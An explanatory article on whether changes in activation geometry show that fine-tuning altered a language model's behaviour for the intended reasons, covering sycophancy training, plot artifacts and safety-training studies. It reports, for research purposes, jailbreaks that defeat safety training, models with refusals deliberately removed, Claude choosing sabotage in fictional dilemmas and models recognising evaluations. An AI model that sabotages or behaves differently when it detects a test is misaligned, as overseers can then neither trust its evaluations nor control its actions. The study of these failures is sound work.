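# Can internal representation geometry show that fine-tuning changed a model's behavior for the right reasons?

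## What does it mean for fine-tuning to work for the right reasons?

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to change the model's behavior, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests or stop agreeing with whatever its users believe. They judge the result mostly by counting how often the tuned model responds as intended to test questions. Many researchers also record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, compare them before and after training, and report a pattern that fits their account of why the training worked. The distances, angles, clusters and directions among those numbers make up the model's *representation geometry*.

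Fine-tuning works for the right reasons when the new behavior comes from the *intended mechanism*, the internal change that the method's designers say produces it. A *rival explanation* is a different internal change that would produce the same behavior on the tests used. Representation geometry supports the intended mechanism only to the extent that rival explanations would not produce the same geometry.

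### Activations, directions and training

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and this list is the *activation* there. The *residual stream* is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

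h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention part has added its share. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input and everything the layers so far have written.

A *direction* is a vector in the same space along which some property varies. A researcher can find a direction for "the user has stated an opinion" by averaging the activations on prompts with an opinion and subtracting the average on prompts without one. The dot product of an activation with that vector roughly measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

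Two training methods recur in this research. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a target answer by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₍<ₜ₎), where q is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Both methods score only the model's outputs, not its activations, so any internal change that produces the wanted answers lowers the loss just as well as the intended change would.

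Researchers test what an internal change does by intervening on it. Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run or another model to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or direction for the same purpose. Steering adds a vector to the activations to shift the model's behavior in a particular way.

### One test score, several mechanisms

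Some language models agree with their users' mistakes, a failing known as sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) described an early remedy, which was to fine-tune models on true and false claims made from labeled examples in 17 public datasets. Each claim was set in a fixed template where an invented professor agreed or disagreed with it, but the correct answer depended only on the claim. Before this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models would endorse the sum 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did. Afterwards, the larger models rejected such sums almost every time, though the smallest began agreeing with all of them.

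The lesson Wei and colleagues intended was that a claim's truth does not depend on who believes it. But no professor in the template ever offers a good argument, so a model that discarded everything users say would have done equally well. The template and the addition test also share an opening, in which the user gives a name and a professorship. A model could have learned to be careful after that opening and nowhere else. Three quite different models can come out of such training, and the usual test cannot separate them:

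| What the model learned | User asserts a mistake, familiar format | User gives sound evidence against the model's wrong answer | User asserts a mistake, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| To weigh the evidence | Keeps the right answer | Corrects itself | Keeps the right answer |
| To ignore any stated opinion | Keeps the right answer | Keeps the wrong answer | Keeps the right answer |
| To recognize the test format | Keeps the right answer | Corrects itself, as before training | Gives in |

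In language processing, this worry goes back to *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", and a model can get this right by noticing that the two sentences share their words. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", because "The actor paid the judge" does not follow from it. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built a test of cases where this shortcut and two related ones fail. Four models that had scored well on the standard test mostly fell below 10% accuracy on these cases, where guessing would have given 50%.

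The "ignores any opinion" row of the table also describes a real result. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to teach four open models to keep a correct answer under pushback, then separately measured how often each model corrected a wrong answer when given evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, caving to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points, but warranted correction fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on how the prompt framed the evidence. On a dataset of questions about obscure entities, the same training method cut caving by 41.9 points and raised correction by about 10. So the training does not always produce stubbornness, and a sycophancy score alone would not have distinguished these two results.

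Finished commercial models show a similar coupling. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Much of the gap in sycophancy may therefore exist because Opus 5 changes its answers less often in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: how often a model changes its answers depends on both how much a claim moves it and how firmly it held the original answer, and post-training alters the firmness far more.

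Current models can also recognize tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. This doesn't show that a given fine-tuning run relied on that ability, but it makes the "recognizes the format" row hard to dismiss.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A paper on an anti-sycophancy method might report that the tuned model agrees with fewer of users' mistakes, that its activations now separate true claims from false ones, and that the method works by strengthening the model's representation of truth. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. The *behavioral claim* is that the model acts differently, which test questions can settle for the inputs tested. The *representational claim* is that the activations changed as predicted, which measuring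 them before and after fine-tuning can settle. The *causal claim* is that the behavior changed because the representation did.

The behavioral and representational claims can both be true while the causal claim is false. Training changes many weights at once, so one change may separate the activations while another, elsewhere in the network, changes the answers. Shapira and colleagues note that a representation can predict a behavior without helping to produce it, so they tested the effect of removing weights. In two open models, they set 1,000 weights to zero, roughly one in ten million, choosing them only from examples of sycophancy. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random weights of similar size. Removing the chosen weights reduced sycophancy and left general abilities nearly unchanged, but it also made the models less responsive to credible sources. This showed that the two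 behaviors depend on some of the same weights, which comparing activations could only have suggested.

The cause of a model's good answers matters even if people only want the behavior, because tests cover a tiny share of the inputs the model will receive, and its behavior on the rest depends on that cause. Suppose two models have the same sycophancy score, but one weighs evidence and the other ignores users. If a nurse pastes in a current dosing guideline that contradicts an incorrect answer from each, the first will correct itself and the second will repeat the error, which no one could predict from their scores.

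*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this gap from Anthropic's work to stop Claude from taking unethical actions, such as sabotage, in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios much like the test, with answers that reasoned about values, reduced the misbehavior rate from 22% to about 3%. A very different and far smaller dataset, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, gave the same improvement on the test. The model trained on advice did better on a separate automated audit, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits. The experiment does not identify the internal difference between the models, but it shows why identifying it would be useful, since their test scores did not reveal it.

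Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another, so even a well-supported causal claim about a mechanism needs checking on kinds of prompts it wasn't tested on.

### How much should a cluster change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. Let M be the intended mechanism and R a rival, and let E be an observation. Then

odds of M over R after seeing E = odds before × P(E | M) / P(E | R)

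The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how strongly each explanation predicted the observation. Even if P(E | M) is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence for the intended mechanism if the rival explanation also made it nearly certain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team says its training taught a model to weigh evidence, but the model may instead have learned to ignore stated opinions. Before examining the model's activations, the team gives each explanation a probability of 0.50. It predicts that the activations will form separate clusters for prompts with mistaken users and prompts with correct users. The chance of seeing these clusters is 0.95 if the model learned to weigh evidence and 0.80 if it learned to ignore opinions. When the clusters appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the probability that the model learned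 to weigh evidence rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

Next the team ablates the direction that separates the clusters and finds that the model goes back to endorsing mistakes. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.80 under the intended mechanism and 0.10 under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 1.19 × 8 = 9.5 and belief in the intended mechanism rises to about 0.90, with nearly all of the overall change coming from the intervention.

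If the clusters had not appeared, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.20, and belief would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.20. With these numbers, the clusters' absence is much more informative than their presence, so a geometric prediction can be worth testing even when its success would prove little. Ten independent observations at a ratio of 1.19 would raise belief to about 0.85, but ten plots of the same activations would raise it much less, because once the first shows two clusters, the other nine almost certainly will too, under either explanation.

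The calculation also assumes only two candidates. A third candidate, such as format recognition, needs its own probabilities, and an experiment that rules out "ignores any opinion" may provide no evidence against it.

### Where else could the pattern come from?

The weak point in the example is the 0.80, because we haven't explained why a model that ignores opinions would show the predicted clusters at all. There are three general alternatives to the interpretation that a geometric pattern reveals the cause of a behavior.

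**The geometry only reflects the output.** The network computes its next token from the residual stream at the last layer. If a model answers "disagree" to mistaken users and "agree" to correct ones, its late activations have to differ between the two groups, however it reached those answers. Clusters in those activations therefore just measure the behavioral result a second time. An intervention may not rule out this rival explanation either, because overwriting a late activation that already encodes "disagree" will change the answer under almost any mechanism. The 0.10 in the example is therefore reasonable only if the team intervenes well before the answer has formed.

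**The geometry tracks a surface cue.** Prompts that differ in the property of interest usually differ in wording as well. Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with the true claim that a sentence "is positive sentiment" and the false claim that it "is not positive sentiment". If a whole dataset followed that pattern, any activation that registered the word "not" would separate true from false. Small features of a prompt can also change behavior substantially. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited a sycophancy benchmark that compares objections raised before and after a model answers. At the benchmark's weaker settings, only the objections raised beforehand named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held equal, the benchmark's reported effect of timing reversed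 in three of five model conditions.

The same doubt applies to a geometric finding by Ma and colleagues. They computed the average shifts in activations caused by pressure and by evidence, and found that the two directions aligned, with a cosine of around 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). They interpret this as a sign of a shared mechanism. But both shifts are measured from a run with no second message, so some of the alignment may reflect only that a second message arrived. A baseline with a neutral second message would help test this. Their patching experiments, as they note, tested the components behind each behavior separately, not whether the two behaviors share a mechanism. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, face the same doubt about their results and have developed controls for it.

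**The geometry is a side effect.** In this case, training did change the geometry, perhaps even for the right concept, but that change does not cause the new behavior. A model might come to separate true claims from false ones more sharply, while its answers improve because it has stopped using the user's sentence. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) starts from earlier findings that ordinary, harmless training data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals or make it more sycophantic. Unplanned changes in activations should be at least as common as these unplanned changes in behavior, and a researcher who compares enough layers and measures will find some that match the prediction. Ablation helps test this explanation, because removing geometry that is only a side effect should leave the new behavior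 largely in place.

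## Can a two-dimensional plot of activations be trusted?

When researchers report that a model's activations form clusters, their evidence is often a scatter plot, which reduces each activation from perhaps 4,096 numbers to two. In the Bayesian example above, the clusters were assumed to exist, but a plot can show clusters that are barely present in the activations or hide strong ones. Which error to expect depends on how the software reduces the activations to two dimensions.

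### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction v₁ along which the activations vary most, then the direction v₂ that varies most among those perpendicular to v₁. If h̄ is the average activation, an activation h appears in the plot at

(v₁ · (h − h̄), v₂ · (h − h̄))

A PCA plot is a projection, so it can shrink distances between points but never stretch them. If the plot shows a gap between two groups, there is a gap in the full space too, though it may be small next to the variation that the plot leaves out. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence, because the groups may still be separate in the full space. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of dimension-reduction methods, applied PCA to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers.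 The first two components held 6.6% of the variance and the plot showed no clear groups, although other methods found clear groups for topics such as video games and mathematics. The directions with the most variance also may not be the ones that affect a model's behavior.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, tries to preserve neighborhoods instead of distances. It starts in the full space, where it gives each activation xⱼ a probability of being a neighbor of xᵢ:

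p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over every k except i

The width σᵢ controls the size of xᵢ's neighborhood. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbors each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts every σᵢ to match it. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the probabilities p(j|i) for a given i, so 30 equally likely neighbors give a perplexity of 30. For n points, the algorithm combines the two probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

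Next, t-SNE gives each activation a position yᵢ in the plane and computes a second set of similarities from those positions:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

This formula comes from a t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than those of the Gaussian curve in the first step. Similarity falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 3 under a Gaussian of width 1, but at about 10 under the t-distribution, so moderately dissimilar points end up far apart on the page.

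Finally, the algorithm moves the points around to minimize the divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Because pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, the penalty is large for separating two neighbors but small for placing two unrelated points at the wrong distance. The distance between two clusters on the plot is therefore a poor guide to how far apart they actually are. Analysts often treat those distances as meaningful anyway, as Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) complain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*.

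UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbors, pulls linked points together, and pushes all points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's clusters look tighter than t-SNE's mainly because it pulls harder.

### How t-SNE can exaggerate clusters

t-SNE is good at showing strong clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it recovers well-separated ones, and Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, illustrate its advantage over PCA with ten groups of points around ten equally distant centers. No plane can hold ten equidistant centers, so a projection has to pile some groups on top of others, while t-SNE can draw all ten apart. Li and Mossel also point out a gap between theory and practice. The proofs concern an early phase of the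 algorithm in which it multiplies the attraction between neighbors, and they assume a multiplier that grows with the number of points, whereas users normally set it to 12.

These guarantees run from clustered data to a clustered plot. A reader of the plot needs the reverse inference, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) examined in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measured clustering with the *silhouette score*. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

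(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means almost no separation relative to the clusters' own width.

In their main theorem, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction, however small, there is a second dataset with that fraction of the first one's silhouette score. At every perplexity, t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both. They built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers, and the two plots were almost indistinguishable. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to 0. They conclude that one can't always infer from the plot how strongly the data are clustered.

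Adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the output of t-SNE unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose there are two clusters, and every point is 1 unit from the other members of its own cluster and 10 units from the members of the other cluster. The silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 100 to 10,001 and 10,100, so the distances become 100.005 and 100.499. The silhouette score falls to about 0.005, but the plot stays the same.

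One way to add C to every squared distance is to give each point its own dimension and move it √(C/2) along that dimension. The content of each prompt has a similar effect on a model's activations, since every prompt differs from every other in many ways unrelated to the concept under study. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such a constant may help t-SNE filter out noise. The weakly clustered dataset also keeps the order of the distances, so each point's nearest neighbors stay the same. But the plot doesn't preserve the size of the separation, which a team needs to know to claim that fine-tuning pushed two groups of activations further apart.

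When all points are almost equally distant from one another, even their arrangement in a t-SNE plot becomes unreliable. Any plot that t-SNE can produce, it can also produce from some dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of one another. Adding PCA or switching to UMAP offers limited protection. When Bergam and colleagues first reduced the data with PCA, as many users do, the plots were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots. UMAP also produced nearly the same clusters for the 2,638 cells and their weakly clustered counterpart.

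t-SNE can fail in the other direction too. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present real datasets whose strong clusters it leaves hidden, and find that real data often violate the assumptions behind the guarantee. Bergam and colleagues hid two clusters of 200 points each, in 2,000 dimensions, by adding a single point at the overall average, which became the nearest neighbor of most of the others. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. A researcher looking for the few prompts on which a fine-tuned model still misbehaves could miss them in the same way.

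### How bad is the distortion in practice?

Much of the measured evidence comes from biology, where researchers also use two-dimensional plots, in their case to show the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbors in t-SNE and UMAP plots. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 shared neighbors. Within groups of cells that were almost equally distant from one another in the original data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4- to 200-fold in the plots. They also built a program that arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, it preserved relationships between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They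 concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that those measures only tested whether the plots preserved distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do. They reproduced the elephant result, then measured how accurately a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbors in the plot. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for two-dimensional PCA and the elephant. The cell types in the real data came from earlier clustering, which might have favored t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

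The defense is convincing, but only in showing that these plots are not arbitrary. It is also compatible with much of what Chari and Pachter measured, since even in the new tests fewer than 40% of each cell's plotted neighbors were its true nearest neighbors. Most plotted neighbors were cells of the same type but not the nearest ones. This suggests that a t-SNE plot of activations may show fairly well which kinds of prompt a model represents similarly, but still be a poor guide to how sharply the model distinguishes them.

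Sharp boundaries in a plot deserve particular suspicion because t-SNE can create them. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) ran t-SNE on 500 points sampled from two overlapping clouds. The algorithm moved points from the overlap to the edges of two tight clusters, even though the data were already two-dimensional and no dimensions had to be discarded. It also split images that a neural network could not clearly classify into well-separated groups. If a team plotted activations for prompts from users who were wrong, right and half right, the half-right prompts might therefore join one of the other two groups, and the plot would show a sharp division that is absent from the activations.

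### Separation from pure noise

Some plots use the labels to choose an axis, such as the line through the average activations of two groups of prompts. With many dimensions and few prompts, this makes almost any two groups look separate.

Suppose the activations are pure noise: each has d numbers, all independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher labels them at random, with n in each group. In any one dimension, the average of a group has variance 1/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2/n. The squared length of the whole difference vector is the sum of d such squared differences, or about 2d/n. Its length is the gap between the two groups in the plot:

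gap ≈ √(2d/n) = √(2 × 4,096 / 200) = √40.96 = 6.4

Each group still has a standard deviation of about 1 along this line, so two random sets of 200 points appear 6.4 standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between them would misplace fewer than one point in a thousand. The gap arises because the two sets differ slightly by chance in every dimension, and projecting onto the line adds these differences together. New activations don't share these chance differences, so when the researcher projects them onto the same line, the two groups overlap almost completely, with averages that typically differ by about 0.1.

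Plotting new data also reveals a real separation. Suppose the groups truly differ by 6 standard deviations along one direction, with everything else as before. The original plot would show a gap of √(36 + 40.96), or about 8.8. New data would show a gap of about 4.1, because the line points only partly in the true direction. With no true difference, the gaps would be 6.4 in the original plot and 0 on new data. Both original plots would look perfectly separated, but the new data would distinguish the two cases. The silhouette score in the full space would be nearly useless here, at around 0.002 even for the real difference, because noise in thousands of other dimensions dominates the distances.

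Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, showed that a plot can separate two groups that don't differ. They drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional noise, and the samples separated cleanly when projected onto a line chosen by a linear classifier. To check for this without new data, they shuffle the labels, find a new line for the shuffled groups, record the gap between them, and repeat this many times. If the original gap is no larger than the shuffled ones, the plot is no evidence of a difference. If it is larger than all of them, Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021), in *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, recommend reporting how many standard deviations it lies above the average shuffled gap, because 100 shuffles can only show that p is below about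 0.01.

The artifact is smaller in real activations because they vary more in some directions than in others. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, an effective dimension of about that size replaces d in the formula. With an effective dimension of 400 and 200 prompts per group, noise alone still produces a gap of 2 standard deviations, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real difference between the groups.

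PCA, t-SNE and UMAP normally don't use the labels, so they avoid this error. But a researcher reintroduces it by looking through many plots and keeping the one in which the labels separate best.

### Choices behind the plot

A researcher has many plots to look through. A model with 32 layers, measured at 3 token positions and drawn at 5 perplexities, gives 480 t-SNE plots of a single set of prompts. Each choice changes what the plot can show:

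- **Layer.** The same prompts can overlap at one depth and separate at another, and late layers carry the risk described earlier, that clusters only repeat the model's answer.
- **Token position.** Most language models read from left to right, so an activation can't depend on words that come later. If two prompts are identical until the user's opinion in the final sentence, their activations are identical up to there too. An average over all positions dilutes whatever happens after the opinion appears.
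- **Prompts.** PCA finds the directions that vary most in the chosen set. Adding French prompts to an English set could make language the first component and push a difference between true and false claims out of the plot.
- **Perplexity.** Liu and colleagues found that low values break continuous data into small false clusters. In one embryo dataset, Chari and Pachter found that common settings changed which cell types overlapped.
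- **Random seed.** *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that each run of UMAP or t-SNE can give a different picture. The algorithms stop at one of many possible local optima, and which one they reach depends on where the points start. De Bodt and colleagues recommend starting from an informative layout instead of a random one. Fixing the seed makes a plot reproducible, but doesn't show that another seed would agree.

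Papers on fine-tuning often place a plot of the original model's activations beside one of the tuned model's. If each plot comes from a separate t-SNE run, clusters may have moved only because the runs started from different layouts. Separate PCA plots have a related problem, since each may use different axes. It is safer to compute one pair of axes, project both models' activations onto it, and report how much of each model's variance the axes capture.

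### What plots are good for

De Bodt and colleagues treat these plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by other means. Their own plots have revealed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and wrong labels, none of which they would have known to look for. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business also often use such plots to confirm what they already believe, which can bias their conclusions.

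A plot of a fine-tuned model's activations can help a team find rival explanations. When the plot shows two clusters, the team can color the same points by prompt length, template and source dataset. If the clusters match the templates as well as they match the users' mistakes, the team has found a possible surface cue. It can then write new prompts in which template and mistake vary independently, choose the layer, token position and direction in advance, and measure the gap in the activations themselves.

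## What does it show when safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters?

Several studies of safety training measure distances in the full activation space, which avoids the distortions of a plot. They compare a model's activations on safe prompts with its activations on unsafe prompts that it should refuse, and usually find that the two groups lie apart. A real gap can still leave open whether the groups are separated by the harm in the request, the wording, or the refusal that the model is about to write.

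### Safety training in an artificial language

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024), an early and detailed study, trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each prompt contains two task symbols followed by 15 to 25 text symbols generated by a grammar. A task is a rule that turns each text symbol into another symbol, and the correct answer is the result of applying both tasks to the whole text. In an English prompt, the task would be a verb such as "design" and the text would be its object.

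"Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe, so a prompt's safety depends on the verb and the object together. To reproduce this, Jain and colleagues used ten tasks and two kinds of text in safety training. Two tasks were unsafe with either kind of text, two were safe with either, and six were safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. The model had to answer safe prompts normally and respond to unsafe ones by repeating a single "null" symbol, which stood in for stock refusals such as "I can't assist".

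They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each at two learning rates. Unlearning adds a second term to the supervised fine-tuning loss to lower the probability of the unwanted answer.

To measure clustering, they computed the mean activation for safe prompts, μ_S, and for unsafe prompts, μ_U, at each layer. For a prompt x with activation a(x), they then calculated

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

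which is positive if the prompt lies closer to the safe mean and negative if it lies closer to the unsafe one. The separation of the clusters is the average τ of the safe prompts minus the average τ of the unsafe prompts.

Suppose the means of the safe and unsafe clusters are 4 units apart, and a safe prompt lies 3 units from the safe mean, at right angles to the line between the means. The prompt is 5 units from the unsafe mean, so τ, the difference between the two distances, is 5 − 3 = 2. If training tightened the safe cluster until the prompt was at the safe mean, τ would rise to 4 although the means had not moved. Doubling every activation would also raise τ to 4, without making the clusters easier to tell apart. Jain and colleagues therefore checked the Fisher criterion, which also rose with safety training. This is the ratio of the variation between clusters to the variation within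 them, and it doesn't depend on the overall scale.

The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers. They lay further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and further apart at the higher learning rate. A clustering algorithm that did not see the labels also recovered the safe and unsafe groups in the deeper layers. The unsafe cluster also changed shape. After DPO, about 62% of its variance lay along a single direction, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

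This geometry reflected a difference between the models that the ordinary test missed. Models trained with all three methods gave the null reply to more than 99% of unsafe test prompts. Jain and colleagues then tried a jailbreak, an input designed to get around safety training, that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one. At the higher learning rate, the models trained with unlearning and DPO followed the instructions 27% and 32% of the time, compared with 88% for the supervised model. The models with wider separation were thus more resistant to this jailbreak, but two other kinds succeeded at least 96% of the time against all three.

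### Scaling the weight change

Jain and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. In their account, training adds a change ΔW to the MLP weights that responds mainly to unsafe prompts. It pushes their activations in directions that the original weights hardly use, and leaves safe prompts almost unaffected. To test this, they built models with the weights

W(α) = W_before + α ΔW

for values of α between 0 and 1.5. Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety training, and setting it to 1 gives the model afterwards, so only the other values could reveal anything new. The separation grew as α increased, including above 1. For supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while it continued to answer safe prompts accurately.

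This experiment is stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed a proposed cause and observed the effect. The clusters were observed in a trained model, and many kinds of training could have produced them. No training run had produced the models with α above 1, so the prediction that they would refuse more reliably could have been wrong.

The experiment supports the claim that the weight change (ΔW) drives both the separation and the refusals, but it can't establish that the separation causes the refusals. Scaling ΔW strengthens everything that training changed, including any other mechanism that could cause the refusals. Some of the study's results also suggest that more separation doesn't always make a model safer. Raising α above 1 increased the separation for all three training methods, but only supervised fine-tuning gained resistance to jailbreaks while keeping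 its accuracy on safe prompts.

### Would a rival explanation produce the same clusters?

The clusters may partly reflect the model's output. Jain and colleagues averaged activations from the last prompt token up to the position that predicts a chosen output token. The model already selects its first output symbol at the last prompt token. That symbol should be null for every unsafe prompt, so the late-layer activations there must share a "null" signal, whatever mechanism produced it. At later positions, the model's input also includes the null symbols it has just generated, which makes the activations even more similar.

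The 62% figure comes from the last prompt token alone, but it has a similar weakness. A model that gives the same reply to every unsafe prompt mainly needs to represent how strongly to favor that reply, while safe prompts require many different first symbols. We would therefore expect almost any mechanism to produce a long, narrow unsafe cluster, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

The differences between training methods are better evidence, since all three methods produced the null reply almost equally often. But a model that gives the null symbol a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.999 will both output it, and the wider separation between clusters might reflect that difference in confidence. Comparing separation on prompts where the models give the null symbol the same probability would help test this.

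The same problem affects the study's explanation of jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues found that activations from successful attacks lie close to those from safe prompts, and concluded that the attacks work by not triggering the safety mechanism. But they analyzed only successful attacks, in which the model by definition answered as it would answer a safe prompt. If the activations partly encode the answer, they would lie close to those from safe prompts however the attacks worked.

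The clusters could also come from differences in wording. Jain and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open models from Meta, with 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. Their safe examples include "write" with "story" and "teach" with "french", and the unsafe ones include "hijack" with "airplanes" and "poison" with "environment". A model could separate these groups by detecting violent vocabulary alone.

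The same instructions did not form clusters in the original pretrained Llama-2, so vocabulary alone can't explain the clusters in the chat version. But the chat version had received general instruction training as well as safety training. Meta did not release a version from between the two stages, so the comparison can't show which stage mattered.

Many studies control wording less than this. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a common method, taking 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory online post, warns that superficial cues in wording and structure can make harmful prompts look easier to distinguish from harmless ones than they are.

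The dataset a prompt comes from can affect a model's activations more than whether the prompt is harmful. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of variation in a model's activations on math problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. In some cases, the directions for one harmful set overlapped more with those for the math problems than with those for the other harmful set. This doesn't contradict the clusters that Jain and colleagues found, because two groups can vary along the same directions and still have different means. But it is risky to treat the gap between any two datasets as a gap between harmful and harmless requests.

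Some of the separation may also predate safety training. In the OLMo post, harmfulness directions taken from late pretraining checkpoints could steer the instruction-tuned model, although directions taken after post-training steered it much more effectively. Separate clusters in the tuned model therefore do not, on their own, show that fine-tuning created them.

### Refusals can disappear while the clusters remain

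If separate clusters were enough to produce refusals, a model that had stopped refusing would have lost them. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested this on 14 models, including some whose safety training other people had deliberately weakened. The test used 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and the same question about a birdhouse. Messenger took the activation at the last token, projected it onto the line through the two group means, and computed

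separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / pooled standard deviation

A second test measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model with refusals removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 57% |
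| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" fine-tune of it | 5.45 | 97% |
| The same Llama model with refusals removed | 3.33 | 93% |
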